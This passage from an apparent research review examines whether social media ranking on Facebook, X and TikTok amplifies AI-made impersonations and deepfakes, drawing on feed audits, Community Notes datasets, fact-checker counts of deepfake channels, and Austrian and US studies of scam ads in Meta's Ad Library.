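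Facebook's feed has changed several times since. In 2021 Meta reduced the visibility of political and civic news. According to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), the political share of people's feeds fell immediately and stayed down, although the number of political posts hardly changed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) also reports that news became less visible. According to *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025), Meta stopped demoting political content in early 2025 and switched to notes written by users.

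Penalties for repeat offenders work only if somebody decides which posts are false. If fact-checkers now give Meta fewer such verdicts, the ranked feed may have lost part of the advantage it had in 2020. A repeat of the experiment could find a smaller difference between the feeds, or an advantage for the unranked one.

### What X's algorithm promotes

The experiment in which X's algorithm ranked news outlets lower took place in the summer of 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the time-ordered feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, which gave the researchers 268,532 posts per feed.

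News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the time-ordered feed and 11.3% in the ranked one. The ranked feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3%, against 21.5% in the time-ordered feed) and entertainment accounts (51.6%, against 42.4%). Accounts that the researchers classed as official supplied about 5% of both feeds. A newsroom that warned its followers about a deepfake of its presenter would therefore have reached fewer of them through the ranked feed, while a warning from an official account would have lost little or no reach.

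The ranked posts also had far more likes, with a median of 933 compared with 40 in the time-ordered feed, and three-quarters of them had at least 174. Part of this gap arises because X picks posts that draw likes, and the extra exposure then brings them more. The gap still suggests that a newly posted fake with no likes rarely gets near the top of the feed. An impersonator could get around this by buying likes or taking over an established account, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test that.

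People who moved from the time-ordered to the ranked feed used X more (by 0.14 standard deviations), and more of them began to follow conservative activists. People who moved the other way showed no significant change in either. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to the accounts people had already followed, whose posts keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the time-ordered feeds of people who had spent the experiment on the ranked feed than in the feeds of those who had stayed on the time-ordered feed throughout.

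The same would apply to a fake celebrity account. Someone who follows it after a recommendation will keep seeing its posts in a time-ordered feed until they unfollow it or the platform removes it. An experiment that only switches ranking off can therefore miss harm that ranking caused earlier.

A year later, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,120 automated accounts instead of human participants. GPT-4o ran each account as one of 14 invented Americans, each with a set age, home city and political outlook. It read each post and decided whether to like it, follow the author, open the replies or ignore it. Every account browsed X's ranked "For You" feed and its time-ordered "Following" feed from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting just after vote counting began in the presidential election.

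Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the ranked feed (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 69.7%), making up about 5.4% of posts instead of 3.9%. Polarising posts, which set social groups against each other, were 32.3% more common. Toxic posts were 80.3% more common for the left-leaning accounts and no more common for the right-leaning ones.

Posts by authors with large followings were only 3.4% more common in X's ranked feed, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, X did not reserve this feed for big accounts, so small size alone does not keep an impersonator out. However, the automated accounts were all new, and X may treat established users differently. The "For You" feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the comparison reflects a change in the pool of posts as well as in their order.

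Guess and colleagues found that a time-ordered feed sharply reduced engagement, but *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated such a feed and found that it increased engagement in about a third of the months. The results of an experiment that runs for a few weeks around an election may not hold in an ordinary month.

### Low-credibility posts under X's published formula

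Researchers can also use X's published code to simulate a change in ranking while holding everything else constant. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 version and ran it on tweets about the 2024 US election. They rated each tweet by the credibility of the website it linked to.

Li and Gao recorded real impressions for 18,884 original tweets. Those that linked to low-credibility sites got on average about a third as many impressions as those that linked to high-credibility sites. Among tweets with the same total engagement, low-credibility ones had more retweets (3.7 against 3.2) and fewer replies (1.6 against 2.1). In X's weighted sum, predicted likes and retweets can make up for missing replies. Li and Gao argue that this gives low-credibility tweets more exposure than they would get if X required thoughtful responses.

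Changing the weights did not solve the problem in the simulation. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, 74.3% shifted exposure towards low-credibility tweets. Li and Gao also tested a rule they call a reflective-threshold gate, under which X would cut a tweet's score unless X predicted that the tweet would get enough replies and quotes. Even a formula that left out likes and retweets achieved only 6.9% of the improvement from that rule.

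The gate would fail against some impersonation scams because it relies on replies as a sign of thought. The fake Kelly Clarkson giveaways, for example, would pass easily if they collected thousands of one-word comments. Li and Gao's ratings also depend on links, so a deepfake video that links to no website would have no rating.

The simulation helps to judge whether the older audits are out of date. X published a new version of its ranker in January 2026 and has since cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. When Li and Gao put these weights into their model, neither the order of the tweets (a correlation of 0.995) nor the exposure of low-credibility tweets changed much. This is only a partial test, because X has also replaced the model that predicts responses. But Li and Gao repeated their analysis with a predictor of the newer type and found the same pattern.

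### Replacing engagement ranking with something else

Few users seem to prefer a time-ordered feed. Only 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using one before they joined. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five other alternatives to engagement ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered, removed or added posts before the page appeared. The final sample contained 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729 who kept the platforms' own ranking.

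Two of the rankers moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced some political posts, either with content that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable or with content that contradicted party stereotypes. The last one added posts from 95 credible news organisations on topics the person already followed.

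Across all five, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. Daily active time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. By comparison, the time-ordered feed of 2020 cut time spent by about a fifth. A platform could apparently change what it promotes without losing much of its audience, although participants reported slightly fewer good experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most social media use happens on phones.

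The ranker that added news comes closest to promoting authentic sources over fakes. It reduced hostility on its own, but the pooled results show no gain in news knowledge. Stray and colleagues did not test whether seeing more genuine journalism helps people recognise a fake bulletin.

### How quickly TikTok follows an interest

TikTok's main feed consists of recommended videos, so a time-ordered version for comparison is harder to find. Le and colleagues instead compared an account that shows an interest with one that shows none. Their program ran the TikTok app on an Android phone, transcribed each video's audio and used a language model to classify the video by topic and mood. It liked videos that matched a chosen topic and skipped the rest. After at least 100 videos, it stopped liking anything and scrolled through 50 more. A control account scrolled through 200 videos without reacting.

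By about the hundredth video, an account that liked pet videos was getting three times as many of them as the control, and one that liked sport was getting twice as many sport videos. Watching a hundred videos would take 50 minutes at half a minute each. Both accounts kept getting these videos at the same rate while the program skipped everything. An account that liked sad videos about mental health was getting twice as many of them as the control by video 125 and three times as many by the end. When the program liked sad videos on any topic, the feed did not differ noticeably from the control.

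Each experiment used a single account, so a second run could easily give different exact ratios. The classifier also got the topic right only 81% of the time in a hand-checked sample. But the pattern is plausible. TikTok appears to learn topics quickly, to learn moods only within a topic, and to retain an interest even after the user stops reacting.

Someone who likes a few videos about cryptocurrency will probably get more of them within an hour, and some may be deepfakes of Elon Musk. It is unknown whether a fake gains more from this than a genuine video on the same subject, because Le and colleagues sorted videos by topic and mood, not by whether the speaker was real.

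### From angry posts to impersonation

The audits of Twitter and X support the claim that ranking can spread hostile posts beyond what people chose to follow. This claim applies best to political deepfakes. A fabricated recording of a candidate insulting voters would provoke the anger that Twitter's ranking favoured in 2023, so the ranking would probably have helped it spread.

Investment and giveaway scams can succeed without provoking anger. The fake bond endorsements worked because they looked like calm, trustworthy news, so neither a toxicity classifier nor an anger rating would flag them. Ranking may still boost such fakes if they draw many clicks or comments, but this is an inference from the ranking formula, not a finding of the experiments on anger.

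The Facebook result applies only to impersonators with a history of posting fakes. Penalties for repeat offenders should limit a Page that has already posted several fakes, if Meta caught them. A new account has no record, and a stolen one, like the Canadian air force recruiter's, has its owner's good record. Neither the 68.8% nor the smaller corrected figure is a useful guide for new or stolen accounts.

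These experiments provide no evidence about paid deepfakes, because Milli and colleagues collected no ads and the program that Le and colleagues used skipped them. A platform could also switch all its users to a time-ordered feed without changing its ad auction.

Researchers could look for unpaid impersonations in existing data, but most of the samples are too small. If one post in 100,000 were a synthetic impersonation, the 268,532 posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from each feed would contain about three, too few for a comparison. At the same rate, the 196 million items that Stray and colleagues recorded would contain about 2,000. Their study had no time-ordered feed, but researchers could use it to test whether any of the five alternative rankers displayed fewer fakes than the platforms' own. They would first have to identify the fakes, and most of the classifiers in these studies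 would miss a cloned voice or an altered face because they read only text or transcripts.

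## How far AI-made posts travel compared with authentic ones

Other researchers collect posts that users have identified as AI-made and measure how many people saw, liked or shared them. The largest of these studies compare AI-made posts with other misleading posts, not with authentic ones, and they do not separate impersonation from other uses of AI.

### AI-made and other misleading posts on X

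Most of the figures come from Community Notes, a system in which volunteers on X write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. X shows a note to everyone once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts that had received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to identify, from the notes, 6,024 posts (7.3%) that the volunteers had described as AI-made.

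Accounts that posted misleading AI-made content had 596,041 followers on average, compared with 881,884 for accounts that posted other misleading content, and were about 16 months younger. Their posts still reached more people.

| Measure | Lead of AI-made posts, simple average | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 40.2% | 12.3% |
| Likes | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Reposts | 16.9% | 15.9% |

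The adjustment controls for the author's follower count, account age and verification status, the month, and the post's topic, tone and format. It removes more than two thirds of the lead in impressions, so most of that lead came from who posted the fakes and what they showed.

The adjusted lead is over other misleading posts, so it does not show that AI-made posts travel further than authentic ones. If misleading posts in this dataset trailed authentic ones by as much as low-credibility tweets trailed high-credibility ones in Li and Gao's data, AI-made posts would get about 37 impressions for every 100 that authentic posts got. The two datasets differ too much for this to be an estimate, but it shows how AI-made posts could get more impressions than other misleading posts and still get fewer than authentic ones.

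Many of the AI-made posts also differ from the fakes that scammers use. The language model rated 77% of the AI-made posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others, and classed 19% as entertainment. Across the whole dataset, more believable posts and posts about health drew fewer likes and impressions, and posts about business drew fewer likes and reposts. A cloned doctor or a fake investment tip has to be believable and concerns health or business, so it may not share the average advantage of AI-made posts.

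*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found a similar pattern in data up to January 2026. It sorted about 150,000 pairs of notes and posts into real pictures or videos with false captions, edited ones, and AI-made ones. It counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts in the dataset, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common among viral videos as among all videos. Falsely captioned material was slightly less common among viral posts, at 0.91 times for images and 0.97 times for videos.

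These ratios depend on very few posts. The image data contain at most about 2,000 posts a month, so about 20 a month count as viral. AI-made images are 16% of the data, so about three of those 20 would be AI-made if they went viral at the same rate as the rest. A ratio of 1.56 raises that number to about five. Chrysidis and colleagues also did not adjust for follower counts.

Both studies depend on which posts the volunteers notice, and this alone could make AI-made posts look more viral than they are. Suppose 1,000 AI-made and 1,000 falsely captioned posts spread equally well: in each group, 900 get 10,000 views and 100 get a million. Volunteers write notes on half of the posts with a million views in both groups. Among posts with 10,000 views, they write notes on 10% of the captioned ones but only 2% of the AI-made ones, because a fabricated image needs a larger audience before somebody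 recognises it. The AI-made posts with notes would then average about 738,000 views, roughly twice the 364,000 for captioned posts with notes.

Volunteers seem to be slower to add notes to AI-made images. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median first note on an AI-made image came after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for a falsely captioned one. The delay fits this bias but doesn't show how large it is.

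### AI images shown to strangers

An earlier study, *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024), measured how far AI-made posts travelled beyond the followers of the accounts that posted them. It covered about 560 hand-checked posts from December 2022 to September 2023 that volunteers had described as AI-made. Together, these posts had more than 1.5 billion views. Three harmless pictures, of Elon Musk, an imaginary Netflix restaurant and some cats, accounted for roughly a seventh of the total.

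Corsi and colleagues divided each post's views by its author's followers and called a post viral if the result was at least ten times the sample median. If the median were two views per follower, an account with 1,000 followers would need 20,000 views and an account with a million would need 20 million. Adjusting for followers can greatly change a comparison. Median views were 744% higher for posts from accounts with a verification badge than for other posts, but median views per follower were only 20% higher.

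The study had no comparison group of ordinary posts, so it cannot show that AI helped any of the AI-made posts in its sample to spread. Images made up 76% of the sample and 77% of the viral posts, so they had almost no advantage in going viral. Most of the videos were political, and many were deepfakes meant to smear or support a politician. Videos had a higher median view count than images, though Corsi and colleagues found videos less likely to go viral.

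*How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made images. The median Page had 71,000 followers. One AI-made picture of a kitchen got 40 million views, making it one of the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Many commenters believed the images were real, and some congratulated children on their paintings when both the children and the paintings were invented. Scam Pages then asked for personal details or offered products that did not exist.

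DiResta and Goldstein suspect that Facebook's ranking supplied part of the audience for the AI-made images they studied. According to Meta's own reports, posts from Pages that users did not follow rose from 8% of Feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. DiResta and Goldstein also began to see more AI-made images in their own feeds after clicking on some. But they chose Pages that used AI heavily and did not compare them with similar Pages that posted photographs. The 24% also covers every kind of recommended post, so it does not measure how often Facebook recommended AI-made ones.

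### Counts of AI-made video in 2025 and 2026

Fact-checkers and journalists have since counted the audiences of AI-made video. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes channels that mix real news about the war in Ukraine with invented attacks, some read by synthetic presenters. Indicator, which investigates online deception, found channels with fabricated court scenes and deepfakes of the former US special counsel Jack Smith. Digital Watch's *AI tools enable large-scale monetisation of political misinformation in the UK* (2025) reports a count by the non-profit group Reset Tech of channels hostile to Britain's Labour government.

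Many of the fakes on TikTok feature Keir Starmer, the British prime minister. The accounts usually take real footage of him or a newsreader and add an AI-made voice announcing a curfew, a tax or a fine. Smith and Maitland (2025) counted such accounts for NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, in *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK’s Prime Minister and Government*. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined a smaller group on Facebook and TikTok in *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025).

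| Count | Accounts | Views | Does it copy real people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab, YouTube | 26 | Over 1.8 billion, lifetime | Mostly invented presenters |
| Indicator, YouTube | 24 | Over 1.7 billion | Some deepfakes of Jack Smith |
| Reset Tech, YouTube | Over 150 | Nearly 1.2 billion in 2025 | No separate figure |
| Smith and Maitland, TikTok | 73 | 943,000 in the first week of December 2025 | Starmer and newsreaders |
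| Full Fact, Facebook and TikTok | 8 | Over 8.4 million | Often a voice like Starmer's |

Most of the billions of views went to AI-made content that doesn't imitate a specific person. The two counts centred on Starmer are far smaller, partly because of the periods and number of accounts they cover. Reset Tech counted a year of views on more than 56,000 videos, about 21,000 per video. Smith and Maitland counted one week of views on 197 videos, about 4,800 per video, and those videos had been online for only days.

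More than a billion of the 1.8 billion YouTube views that DFRLab counted went to a single channel. The lifetime total may also include views of older, ordinary videos, because some of the channels are years old and DFRLab thinks their owners may have turned them into AI content farms in 2025. Indicator avoided this problem by leaving out a channel with more than 800 million views that had only recently started to post AI-made legal videos.

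All five counts started from a search for fakes, so they cannot show what share of the videos that TikTok, YouTube or Facebook recommends are AI-made, or whether authentic videos on the same subjects did better.

### Clones and the people they copy

Pairing a clone with the person it copies is a natural way to compare the reach of AI-made and authentic posts. Fact-checkers have documented many clones in detail, but the best-documented cases have no reach figures for the real person.

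Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) describes a TikTok video made from altered footage of a conference talk by David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool. In it he appears to describe a made-up menopause symptom, "thermometer leg", and recommend a probiotic. A colleague told him about the video on 11 August 2025. It had 7,691 likes and 459 comments by the time TikTok banned the account, after Full Fact wrote to the company on 24 September. The same account had posted other clones, including eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, but none came close to that audience.

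*A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, found videos in which the American political scientist John Mearsheimer appears to analyse world affairs in Spanish for more than 15 minutes at a time. Mearsheimer says he barely speaks Spanish. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) identified TikTok accounts that imitated Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, two orthopaedic surgeons who host the podcast *Talking With Docs*.

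| Person copied | Reach of the copies | Time online | The person's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Taylor-Robinson | Over 365,000 views for one TikTok video | At least 44 days | None on TikTok |
| John Mearsheimer | 15 YouTube channels with over 170,000 subscribers in total | Channels created between October 2025 and January 2026 | Has his own videos; no audience figure |
| Hosts of *Talking With Docs* | Some of 18 TikTok accounts, most with hundreds of thousands of followers | No figure | Has a podcast; no audience figure |
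| Keir Starmer | 73 TikTok accounts with nearly a million followers in total | First videos in May 2025; 38 accounts still live on 8 December | No audience figure |

Taylor-Robinson has no TikTok account, so his clone had no authentic posts from him to compete with. Selbie does not use social media at all. Mearsheimer makes videos, but a Spanish speaker looking for his views would have found mainly the clones. Where there is no authentic post to rank, an impersonator does not need the system to rank a fake higher. Taylor-Robinson's recorded talks were enough to make the clone, so anyone who has spoken on camera can become a target without ever having posted anything.

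Researchers could compare the reach of real and fake posts when the impersonated person also posts. For *Talking With Docs*, they could record each real and fake video's views a week after publication, along with the account's follower count at the time. They would have to collect the figures early, since Maldita.es found that some of the Mearsheimer channels had replaced the deepfakes with videos of village life in Pakistan under the same links, which left the old view counts on the new videos.

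Altered photographs would make it even easier to match AI-made posts with authentic ones. In November 2026, *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Dupré, 2026) traced fake pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus on X to the real photographs behind them. The fakes showed her emaciated in one post and much heavier in another a week later. A researcher could compare how far the fake and the original spread when accounts of similar size post them.

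Several AI clones of the same person can stream at once. *AI deepfakes spur calls for more control* (Jiang, 2025) reported that the Chinese actress Wen Zhengrong seemed to host three livestreams simultaneously, with different outfits and products. When Wen joined one stream and asked, "If you were Wen Zhengrong, who am I?", the hosts blocked her, according to City News Service's *Deepfakes Are Turning Celebrity Images into Scams; It's Time to Fight Back*. Even if each clone drew a smaller audience than she did, the three together might draw a larger one.

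### Source bias

Ranking software might also favour AI-made text for reasons unrelated to viewers. Source bias is the tendency of some search and ranking models to score machine-written text above human-written text on the same subject. Dai, Zhou and colleagues described it in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024). They had a language model rewrite human-written passages without changing the meaning, then ran search queries on a collection containing both versions. Neural search models, which represent the meanings of queries and passages as lists of numbers and compare them, tended to rank the rewritten version higher. Older methods that count matching words did not.

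One explanation is that language models write smooth, predictable text. Neural search models are built on related language models, so they may score such text as a closer match to the query.

Dai and colleagues worked with fixed collections of documents, so their result does not show that any live feed ranks AI-made posts above authentic ones. If the effect carried over to search on social platforms, a chatbot's script for a cloned doctor could rank above the doctor's own words. A feed, however, has no query to match, and for an investment video the face, voice and picture may affect the predicted response more than the wording does.

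Source bias is more likely to be found in search on social platforms. Science Feedback searched TikTok for "doctor advice", followed the app's suggestions for similar accounts, and found its 18 fake doctor accounts within a few hours. This shows that TikTok's search and suggestions lead to fake doctors, but not that TikTok ranked them above real ones, because Science Feedback did not count the real doctors in the same results.

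### What could explain the extra reach

Novelty may be one reason AI-made posts spread further than authentic ones. In the sample that Corsi and colleagues collected, views of AI-made posts peaked at more than 300 million in March 2023, when the image generator Midjourney released its fifth version and a fake picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket spread worldwide. Chrysidis and colleagues found AI-made posts over-represented among viral ones in most months up to January 2026, with peaks in mid-2024 and mid-2025. This suggests that novelty isn't the only reason, since if it were, the advantage should have faded as people got used to such images. However, each new generator produces images that people have not seen before.

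Posting volume explains the large view totals better than it explains the lead on X. The TikTok accounts that Smith and Maitland found had posted 6,042 videos since May 2025, and 39 of the accounts posted a claim about the same imaginary curfew. If one video in a thousand passes 500,000 views, 6,042 videos will produce about six hits, while a press office that posts 100 genuine videos will probably have none. Viewers would then see the fakes more often even if the ranking system treated every video alike. Volume cannot explain the lead on X, because Drolsbach and colleagues measured reach per post, and the accounts behind AI-made posts had fewer posts in the dataset (1.4 each, against 2.4).

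TikTok's payments to creators can make posting many videos worthwhile. TikTok pays for views once an account has 10,000 followers and 100,000 views within 30 days, and 61 of the 73 accounts met the conditions that Smith and Maitland could check. At the $4 to $8 per thousand views that creators report, the 161 videos posted in one week by the accounts still active would have earned about $15 to $30 each. That is a good return for someone who reuses old footage and a synthetic voice, though it would be small for a film crew. TikTok does not disclose which accounts it pays, so it is not publicly known whether these accounts earned anything.

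Some of the engagement may also be fake. Victoire Rio, who directs the research group What To Fix, told Smith and Maitland that content farms use fake accounts to "generate the early engagement necessary to game platforms' recommender systems". After a British by-election in 2024, X users posted misleading comments under a deepfake of Starmer to make it look real, according to the BBC's *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X*. A touring band's Facebook Page had about 9,400 followers before somebody took it over and renamed it "Life Nature". It then gained more than 300,000 followers in a week, which DiResta and Goldstein regard as suspicious. None of these cases shows how many real viewers the fake engagement brought.

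On X, AI-made posts attract mostly likes, while falsely captioned ones draw more reposts and replies per like. Bought likes could explain this, but people also tend to like a funny picture without having anything to say about it. X's ranking weights replies far more heavily than likes, so its reply prediction should have helped the falsely captioned posts more. If ranking lifted the AI-made posts, it probably did so through other predictions, such as how long people look at an image or watch a video.

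Daily view counts for the clone of Taylor-Robinson could show how much ranking contributes. A few days after his family complained, TikTok told them it would stop recommending the videos, but it left the videos online for weeks. If daily views collapsed on the day of that change, recommendations had supplied most of the audience. If views barely changed, people were finding the videos through shares, searches or the account's own followers. TikTok has the daily figures, but Full Fact could report only the final total.

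## Counting fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram

Paid fakes are better documented publicly than unpaid ones because Meta lists the ads on Facebook and Instagram in its Ad Library, a searchable public database. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires Meta to keep each ad there for at least a year and name whoever paid for it. The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Several research groups have used the database since 2025 to count scam ads. Some counted many kinds of fraud and others counted a single kind, such as Medicare scams, but none of their totals covers AI-made impersonation alone.

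### The Austrian count

KommAustria, the regulator that enforces the DSA in Austria, commissioned the study that found 634,041 fraudulent or problematic ads. Auer and colleagues began with frauds that consumers had reported to an Austrian warning site, Watchlist Internet. They searched the Ad Library for typical phrases, such as product names, promises and the names of celebrities. They then took new phrases from the same advertisers' other ads and searched again, repeating this until they found nothing new. A program collected the matching ads that Meta had shown between September and November 2025, and the researchers removed duplicates and legitimate businesses by hand.

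| Type of fraud | Ads | EU reach (millions) | Mean reach per ad | Share Meta had removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 448,699 | 620.6 | 1,383 | 82% |
| Investment fraud | 83,216 | 126.7 | 1,522 | 78.2% |
| Fake shops that imitate brands | 28,276 | 65.9 | 2,332 | 41.6% |
| Dubious dietary supplements | 27,171 | 53.8 | 1,981 | 52% |
| Job fraud | 18,140 | 17.3 | 952 | 78% |
| Subscription traps | 17,779 | 102.4 | 5,760 | 4.5% |
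| "Ghost stores" posing as local family shops | 9,955 | 21.4 | 2,150 | 26.9% |
| Loan fraud | 805 | 0.2 | 293 | 11.8% |
| All | 634,041 | 1,008.3 | 1,590 | 62.4% |

The study's summary calls the 1.008 billion "impressions", while its table calls it "reach". According to a footnote, it is the number of accounts each ad reached, summed over all ads. Someone who saw five different ads therefore counts five times, but repeat views of the same ad add nothing. The total is not a count of people, and the number of impressions was probably higher. The average ad reached about 1,590 accounts.

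Meta limits how many queries a researcher can send, so for gambling the team collected only a week of ads for one very common search term and multiplied the results by 13. The total of 634,041 ads therefore includes more than 400,000 that the researchers estimated. The published removal rate of 62.4% seems to describe only the roughly 220,000 ads they collected. Applying the table's removal rates to all 634,041 ads gives an overall rate of about 75%, while counting only a thirteenth of the gambling total gives 62.3%.

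Auer and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they could find only ads with recognisable phrases. However, the Austrian total also includes misleading offers that may not be criminal, so it isn't a lower bound for fraud in the strict sense. Most of the phrases were German, so the EU total mainly reflects German-speaking countries. The European Commission estimates that fraudulent ads in the EU receive billions of impressions (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*).

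### Investment fraud and borrowed names

Four search phrases, including "AI trading" and "ChatGPT shares", returned more than 90% of the ads for investment fraud, the category that includes the Musk and Starmer videos. Much of this category therefore consists of ads that mention AI but may not have been made with it.

Impersonation is easier to see in the names of the advertising accounts. One account, which used the name of the broker Trade Republic, ran 15,999 ads. Four more, named after the German finance influencer Philip Hopf or the podcast he co-hosts, ran another 10,754. Together, these five accounts ran almost a third of the investment ads, so impersonation was common even when counted only by account name. Auer and colleagues describe a deepfake in which Hopf appears to announce an insider tip, but they do not count how many ads contained deepfakes.

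The researchers also report that scammers had moved from television presenters to people with financial authority, such as the former Austrian finance minister Hans Jörg Schelling. Part of that shift could come from the method, because they had to drop some celebrities whose names returned no search results and chose their examples from the most productive remaining phrases.

Of the investment ads that Meta had not removed, 87% sent people to Facebook Messenger. A year earlier, scammers had mostly used fake news pages that asked for a telephone number, the method that deceived Karen, the former police officer from Belfast. When the scam moves to a private chat, researchers and regulators have no web page to examine.

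The study found that 71% of the Austrian accounts these ads reached belonged to men, although the advertisers did not target by sex. Among supplement ads, 94% had no age or sex targeting, and people aged 45 or over made up 74% of the Austrian reach. These patterns are what one would expect if Meta's delivery system showed ads to the users most likely to respond. But the Ad Library shows only targeting by age, sex and place, so the advertisers may have selected people by interest or uploaded lists of earlier customers. A real broker's ads might also reach mostly men.

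Two earlier counts by the same institute deal more directly with impersonation. Between January and April 2024, it found 9,000 ads that misused the names and pictures of 25 Austrian celebrities. The ads reached about 200,000 accounts a day in Austria. Between January and July 2025, it found 4,632 supplement ads, many of which misused the identities of well-known doctors. These ads had a combined reach of 21.5 million, or about 4,600 accounts per ad, nearly three times the average in the later study. AI Forensics' *A Pill Hard To Swallow* counted more than 46,000 health scam ads that Meta delivered over 292 million times in the EU, or about 6,300 impressions per ad. Each count used its own search terms and period, so these differences don't show that a famous doctor draws a larger audience.

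### What a removal rate leaves out

Meta had removed 62.4% of the ads by the time the researchers collected them, but this does not mean that it prevented 62.4% of the exposure. The reach figures include accounts that the removed ads reached before Meta took them down.

| When Meta removes the 62 ads | Share of ads removed | Share of exposure prevented |
|---|---|---|
| After each has reached 200 accounts | 62% | 56% |
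| After each has reached 1,800 accounts | 62% | 6% |
| After the campaigns have ended | 62% | 0% |

The case in the last row may be common. Only 16.2% of the ads in the Austrian study carried a notice that the ad itself had broken the rules, while 46.9% carried a notice that Meta had "later disabled" the account or Page behind the ad. The second kind of notice can appear on an ad that finished running days earlier.

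Auer and colleagues found new ads from Facebook Pages that Meta had already marked as disabled. Scammers often return under a slightly different name, but these had kept the original Page, with the same Page ID.

### Why most ads last hours or days

Most of the ads ran for between a few hours and a few days. For some types of fraud, more than two thirds ran for less than a day. Auer and colleagues assume that scammers deliberately replace each ad before Meta's reviewers can catch it. But the ads may also be short-lived because Meta stops them quickly or because some campaigns run out of money.

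Faster review would further reduce the ads' reach if Meta is ending them, but it would help little if the scammers are ending them, unless Meta also blocked the replacements.

Researchers could test whether removal or rotation explains the short lifespans by comparing ads within one type of fraud. If investment ads that Meta never removed also ran for less than a day, rotation would be the more likely cause. The study does not break down lifespans this way, and its other figures are mixed. Subscription traps, such as IQ tests that hide a paid subscription, had the lowest removal rate (4.5%), long runs and by far the highest reach per ad. This suggests that enforcement shortens the other campaigns, although operators in a legal grey area also have less reason to rotate their ads. Loan fraud also had a low removal rate, but its ads reached only 293 accounts each.

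### Scam advertisers who had passed an identity check

The DSA requires the Ad Library to name whoever paid for an ad, but Meta lets advertisers enter any name and does not check it. The Austrian data contain payers called "369" and "wsdggggg", and in many cases "facebook". A payer called "1" is listed on 11,712 job-fraud ads. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether different payer names belong to different scammers.

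Meta applies a stricter rule to political ads in the United States, requiring advertisers to submit an official identity document and an American postal address. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* (October 2025) shows that this check can achieve little by itself. The American watchdog group examined the biggest political advertisers on Meta over four periods, the longest 90 days, for signs of fraud. It classed advertisers as scammers if they met at least two of five criteria, such as offering a government benefit that fact-checkers had exposed as fake or running ads that Meta had already removed as deceptive.

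The group found 63 such advertisers. Together they had run more than 150,600 political ads and spent $49 million, an average of about $780,000 each. Meta had removed ads from all 63 within the previous year. It had disabled 35 of the accounts, six of them only after they had spent more than $1 million each. On 30 September 2025, 30 of the 63 were still advertising.

Several of these ads clearly used synthetic impersonation. One changed Donald Trump's words in footage of his April 2025 speech in the White House Rose Garden so that he appeared to promise every American $5,000. Others showed invented statements by Senator Bernie Sanders and by Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. Meta requires political advertisers to disclose digitally altered footage of real people, but the group found no disclosure on the Trump ads.

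The $49 million does not measure deepfake spending, however. In the 90 days to 1 July 2025, 45 of the advertisers spent more than $18 million. About a third of that came from a few accounts that the group describes as selling political merchandise with hidden subscriptions or promoting investment newsletters. Some of the businesses behind them say they have refunded customers who complained. The method also finds only large spenders, so it cannot show how many small scammers the identity check keeps out.

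An identity check verifies who is paying for an ad but not what the ad says. It deters scammers who fear prosecution or can't return under another name. The group also doubts that Meta ran the check carefully. One account, Health Benefits for Seniors, spent more than $900,000 even though its ads lacked the website or postal address that Meta requires.

### Deepfakes aimed at people over 65

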